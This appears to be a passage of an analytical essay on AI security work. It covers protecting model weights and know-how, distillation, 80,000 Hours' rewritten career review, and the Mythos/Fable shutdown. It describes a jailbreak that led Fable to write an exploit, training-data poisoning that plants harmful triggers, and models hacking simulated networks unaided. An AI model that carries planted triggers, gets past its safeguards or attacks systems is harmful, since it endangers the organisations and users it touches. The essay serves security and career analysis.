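### Why know-how is harder to guard

Weights are large files that a company can keep in a few places, while know-how is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the valuable parts of this know-how "algorithmic insights", meaning new techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. They consulted 20 experts and listed 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories as before. Six were new, such as drawing secrets out of someone in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder and learning from former employees.

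Some of the most valuable ideas are also the easiest to pass on, and a bandwidth limit of 1 megabit per second would not stop people from sharing them in conversation. Participants in RAND's workshop said someone could give away an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in a chat at a party.

Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while stolen know-how, such as a better training method, can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided they have the computers, data and engineers to use it. By one estimate, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

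Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation as the main defence, dividing the work so that few people know all of it. At the highest level, researchers might work only at approved secure sites, face restrictions on travel and even live where they work. The experts generally agreed that strong protection would be very expensive, but disagreed on whether it would be worth it. AI research also depends on people combining ideas from different areas, so a company that imposes these restrictions could lose some of the progress it is trying to protect.

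### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also imitate a model without breaking in. In distillation, the rival sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model has different weights but learns to behave similarly. Nevo said the copy is usually, though not always, worse than the original, and that developers routinely use the technique.

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six AI firms based in China of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported. The accusation concerns the models' abilities, not their weights. A company could keep its weights safe and still have this problem, because it has to send answers to its customers. It can limit how much each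 account asks and look for suspicious patterns, but these measures are different from those used to secure a server.

Nevo distinguished distillation from extraction, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to work out the actual weights. Researchers had recovered one layer of some OpenAI models this way, but he knew of nobody who had extracted a whole frontier model. Some of RAND's experts expected full extraction to be trivial, while others called it mathematically impossible.

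Distillation makes secrecy less valuable, and so do open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cites researchers who say that China's embrace of such models is narrowing its gap with the United States. If anyone can download an equally dangerous model six months later, perfect security has only delayed access by six months. Nevo argued that a stolen model capable of something terrible stays dangerous however good its successors are. That is true, but it applies equally to a model that its developer gives away. The case for guarding weights is therefore strongest for models well ahead of anything public.

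### Who benefits from strong security

Karnofsky said he wanted people with good values to control more of the most powerful AI systems and use them to enforce law and order. His argument is less attractive to anyone who doubts that the companies or governments in charge will have good values. If nobody else can obtain a powerful model, fewer rivals could resist its owner if the owner misused it. Strict compartmentalisation could add to this danger, because fewer employees would know enough to notice wrongdoing. RAND's 2026 recommendations include whistleblower protection from the second level up, which would help, but only with wrongdoing that employees can see.

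Help from national security agencies would also give a government more influence over the company. This is a stronger reason to combine strong security with outside oversight than to leave the weights easy to steal, since theft would give power to whoever had the best hackers rather than to the public.

Another worry is that strong security could provoke an attack. A state that expects to steal a rival's model has less to fear from falling behind. If it can't steal the model, it may be more tempted to sabotage the project or bomb a data centre before the rival gains a decisive lead. Zabel and Muehlhauser's race argument favours strong security, because a project that fears theft has a reason to rush. Which effect is larger probably depends on how big a lead each side expects and whether they can make credible agreements. No one has been able to observe either effect at the capability levels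 that matter most.

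## The 2026 rewrite as "AI security"

By 14 February 2026, Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had published a shortlist of AI security problems that needed more people. The list was Chaver's own view, not the foundation's. 80,000 Hours thanks Chaver in its rewritten review, which covers many of the same topics.

### A shortlist of neglected problems

Chaver looked for security problems that matter for catastrophic risk, then estimated how many people had contributed to solving each one.

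| Problem on the shortlist | Estimated contributors |
|---|---|
| Keeping model weights and algorithms from thieves | 30–40 |
| Protecting models from tampering | 30–50 |
| Controlling who can use powerful models, and for what | 2–10 |
| Verifying what large computing centres are doing | 20–30 |
| Getting useful work from AI systems that may not be trustworthy | 5–15 |
| Preventing and responding to AI systems that run without permission | 1–5 |

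These ranges add up to between 88 and 150 people. Chaver estimated the total at about 120, who together did the work of 40 to 60 people working full-time.

The estimate came from listing organisations and judging how many people at each worked on relevant projects. Chaver called the investigation "relatively shallow" and thought it had probably missed independent and unpublished research. It also counted only people who had significantly advanced the work with existential risk in mind, so it probably leaves out most of the people who handle day-to-day security at AI companies. The estimate is reasonable evidence that few people are trying to solve these problems, but it doesn't measure how well the companies staff their security teams.

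Chaver expected progress to come in stages. A research group such as RAND sets a goal and proposes ways to reach it, engineers turn the proposals into usable technology, and AI companies adopt it because a supplier sells it to them, an industry standard includes it or a law requires it. Research was the most mature stage. RAND's report on model weights had become a voluntary standard that appeared in the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, had promoted verifying where AI chips are. That idea later appeared in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and Nvidia developed it into a feature. But for many other proposals, Chaver found no organisation outside the AI companies that was doing the engineering.

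Chaver considered several objections to security work reasonable. One was that a superintelligent AI could evade any protection, so people should work only on giving AI the right goals. Chaver thought security would matter most if AI became dangerous before researchers had managed to give it the right goals. Security also has well-defined problems and established techniques, so people can make concrete progress on it.

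### What 80,000 Hours changed

In April 2026 the menu on 80,000 Hours' website still listed the review as "Information security in high-impact areas", though it already grouped it with AI-focused careers. The rewritten review was online by 19 June. It mentions a government order of 12 June, so 80,000 Hours must have finished that version between those dates. The last known change before then was the addition of the section on advanced AI, which appears in the June 2023 recording.

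Bloomfield's review opened with the forged email to John Podesta and told both beginners and professionals about protecting many kinds of organisation. The new review opens with an AI model that is very good at finding software flaws. It covers only the parts of AI security that 80,000 Hours considers highly relevant to preventing catastrophe, and excludes ordinary security jobs that use AI tools. Its label is "Recommended for those with security experience".

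Because its scope is narrower, the new review has much less advice for readers who want to protect biologists. Laboratories that hold dangerous genetic sequences need protection as much as they did in 2023, but the review discusses biology mainly in terms of how terrorists might misuse an AI model.

80,000 Hours also disagrees with Chaver about some kinds of work. Chaver thought that red-teaming AI models, testing their hacking abilities and securing critical infrastructure were important but already relatively well supplied with money, people and attention. Critical infrastructure security alone had an estimated 150 to 200 contributors. 80,000 Hours includes all three in its advice and doesn't rank them below the rest.

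The disagreement about red-teaming is smaller than it looks, because Chaver also wanted people with a state's offensive skills to red-team new defences. The target matters when a specialist is choosing between two red-teaming jobs, because a new system for protecting weights probably has fewer people testing it than a popular chatbot does.

### Mythos and Fable

The model in the new opening is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 7 April. Anthropic wrote that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and worked with partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation to repair important software. According to 80,000 Hours, Firefox's developers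 fixed more security bugs in their first month with Mythos than in the whole previous year.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive work, while Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either version. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites an official who confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. 80,000 Hours writes that the government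 forced the company to disable Fable, which is right about the effect but leaves out that the order covered only foreign nationals.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains what had alarmed the government. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. With their prompts, Fable identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tried the same tasks on weaker models. Many of them found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit. The company concluded that the jailbreak gave access only to routine defensive work, and that recalling models on such grounds would halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion and supplied most of the technical details.

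The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The commerce secretary confirmed this, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. Fable was back online on 1 July.

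80,000 Hours called the government's response "haphazard" and used it to argue that more security experts should apply for government jobs. The episode supports this fairly well. Anthropic itself pointed out that the industry had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was. It proposed a measure based on how much ability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many tasks it helps with, how easily the attacker can use it in an attack and how easily others can discover it. Because nobody stole anything, the episode adds little to the argument about stolen weights.

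### Outside attackers, misaligned AI and verification

80,000 Hours divides the work into three areas, the first of which is protection against outside attackers. Besides theft and distillation, this area includes attacks on a model's training data. An attacker could plant text that teaches the model to behave harmfully whenever a certain trigger appears, or to serve the attacker's goals persistently. One task is developing ways to find and remove such text before training. 80,000 Hours thinks AI companies are especially good places to do this work. It also suggests government bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), think tanks such as RAND and IAPS, and groups that help companies reach RAND's highest security level.

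The second area, AI control, is about limiting the harm an AI system could do from inside an organisation if it pursued goals its users didn't intend. People work on it at nonprofits such as Redwood Research, in government, at universities and at AI companies.

The last area, verification, is checking whether companies and governments follow rules on AI. If the United States and China agreed to limit the training of very powerful models, each would fear that the other was training one in secret. Without a way to check, both might keep racing. Zabel and Muehlhauser mentioned a related hope in 2019, but 80,000 Hours now gives verification the same prominence as protection against theft.

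One approach uses signed attestations, in which a chip signs a statement of its identity and location with a secret cryptographic key. A registry with the matching public key can check that the statement came from that chip and that nobody altered it. Anyone who extracted the secret key could forge statements, so designers would keep it in a secure enclave, a protected part of the chip. The chip's packaging could also detect and report tampering or unauthorised movement.

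A security specialist might test a prototype by trying to extract its key or open the packaging without triggering a report. This kind of security is demanding because the country under inspection may have the chips in its own buildings and could spend years studying them. Signatures don't help with chips that nobody registered, so inspectors would need to track chips from the factory onwards. They would also need evidence of what the chips were computing, since a chip's location doesn't show whether it is training a forbidden model.

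80,000 Hours also counts testing a new model's hacking abilities as part of this area, because a model might break agreed limits or create dangers that defenders need to know about. For verification work, it suggests working in government or at IAPS, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the security company Irregular, or the Institute for Security and Technology.

### Security first, AI later

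The biggest change for readers is the advice on who should apply. 80,000 Hours argues that most people can learn the AI they need more easily than security, because the AI knowledge is mostly conceptual and they can teach it to themselves or pick it up at work. The security mindset takes time and practice, and 80,000 Hours thinks the problems are too urgent for AI specialists to spend years developing it.

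It adds that most leaders in AI safety know a lot about AI but have little practical security experience, so they sometimes reinvent existing methods. For example, much early AI control research didn't use helpful ideas from sandboxing, the established practice of running software in an isolated environment. A colleague with security experience might have suggested them at the start.

80,000 Hours now largely agrees with the 2019 commenter that it might be better to recruit practitioners than to train newcomers. But it is easier to teach practitioners how AI works than to get them to care about catastrophic risks. 80,000 Hours says a focus on those risks helps a candidate, and Chaver wanted to fund training about AI risk for security engineers, though it isn't clear how many of them it would persuade.

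80,000 Hours says the greatest shortages are in infrastructure security, verification and hardware. People with deep security experience who also understand modern machine learning well are even rarer. Experience in management or research helps, because the field has far more junior than senior people and many of the methods it needs don't exist yet. Much of the most important work is in the United States, followed by Britain, and some of it requires a security clearance.

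80,000 Hours describes five kinds of role:

- Research on problems that have no established solution, including work by formal verification experts.
- Engineering and defence at AI companies, government agencies and other critical organisations.
- Entrepreneurship, for people who can build products that AI companies will want to adopt.
- Policy and technical advice, especially on how to check compliance with rules.
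- Fieldbuilding, such as training professionals, organising peer review and helping people find jobs.

It also mentions grantmaking, which requires no previous experience of giving grants.

Chaver was more cautious about start-ups. They have to persuade customers to buy, which helps good technology spread, but customers may not yet want security that comes close to protecting them against a state's top-priority attack. Chaver thought a start-up could still help if its early products made the eventual solution cheaper or better.

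80,000 Hours tells experienced people to start applying immediately. It offers beginners much less than Bloomfield did, and doesn't repeat the 2023 route through an IT help desk. It suggests that beginners quickly become expert in one narrow subject, join a research fellowship such as MATS, Astra or SPAR, or work with a leading research group. But it also warns that many organisations have few staff with security experience, that newcomers may get little management or feedback, and that their work may go unused. Those conditions suit people who already know the job, so the advice is difficult for beginners to follow.

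### What the jobs pay

80,000 Hours says that frontier AI companies pay a lot, that even nonprofits and small companies can match the pay of other security jobs, and that government pays less. In October 2026, Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed an AI security researcher job at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, for $214,000 to $280,000 in San Francisco or £144,000 to £189,000 in London.

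The American salary is about 1.7 to 2.2 times the May 2025 median for US information security analysts. A salary well above the median is unsurprising, because San Francisco is expensive and the job is for a specialist who can do original research. One advertisement fits the claim that small organisations can pay well, but doesn't show what they usually pay or how government and the largest AI companies compare.

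### Attacks without human help

In June, 80,000 Hours wrote that AI systems "aren't yet capable of launching sophisticated end-to-end attacks without human help." The sentence was still there on 18 October, although 80,000 Hours had by then reworded its offer of one-on-one advice. The claim was already debatable when the review came out. In April, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, had tested the model Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. However, the network was small and weakly defended, so 80,000 Hours could fairly say that this was not a sophisticated attack.

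OpenAI's next models were much better. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from September, includes a test of whether a model can carry out a full attack, including planning and recovering from mistakes. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On a separate set of challenges that used real software and hardware, Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" ones but none of the "Elite" ones. OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold, which a model can meet by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

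The AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) on 1 December. Zero Energy is the institute's hardest simulated network. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the network's designers modelled likely threats, reviewed the design's security and did not deliberately leave a way in. Both Astra models broke in without human help in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

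80,000 Hours' sentence is therefore out of date. The test conditions still matter when estimating the danger to a real company. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which a member of the public would have to get past. No security team was watching the network, whereas many companies have staff who might notice an intruder within five hours. A setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

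The institute's choice to switch off the safeguards was realistic for a stolen model, because a thief with a copy of the weights could do the same. The result strengthens the case for protecting weights, since whoever stole such a model would get a cheap and capable hacking tool along with its other abilities.

### More work, but perhaps not more workers

80,000 Hours also wrote that it was unclear whether AI would help attackers more than defenders. In September an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued that attackers had the advantage for now because defenders couldn't yet use AI as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). One likely reason is that companies have to be sure an automated change won't break their own systems, while attackers don't mind causing other damage.

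Two months later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. But *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that the attackers were exploiting known weaknesses. AI had made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that after the Zero Energy result the agency told organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack.

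All this means more security work, but there is little direct evidence yet on whether it means more security jobs. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Somebody has to decide which flaws are urgent and make sure the fixes reach the people who need them. But AI also helps teams find and fix flaws, and Firefox's record month shows how many more they can fix with it.

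Anthropic's response to its own models points towards higher demand at AI companies. In the month before Fable's release, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards, but it did so by moving people from other teams, which didn't necessarily create openings for outsiders. After the shutdown, it began setting up a team to monitor reports of jailbreaks around the clock.

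The outlook is probably worse for simple technical tasks. In 2023 Bloomfield suggested that beginners recreate a famous software flaw and exploit it. That is still a good way to learn, but when Anthropic investigated the Amazon report, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit. A beginner who can do only that will find it harder to offer an employer something a cheap model can't.
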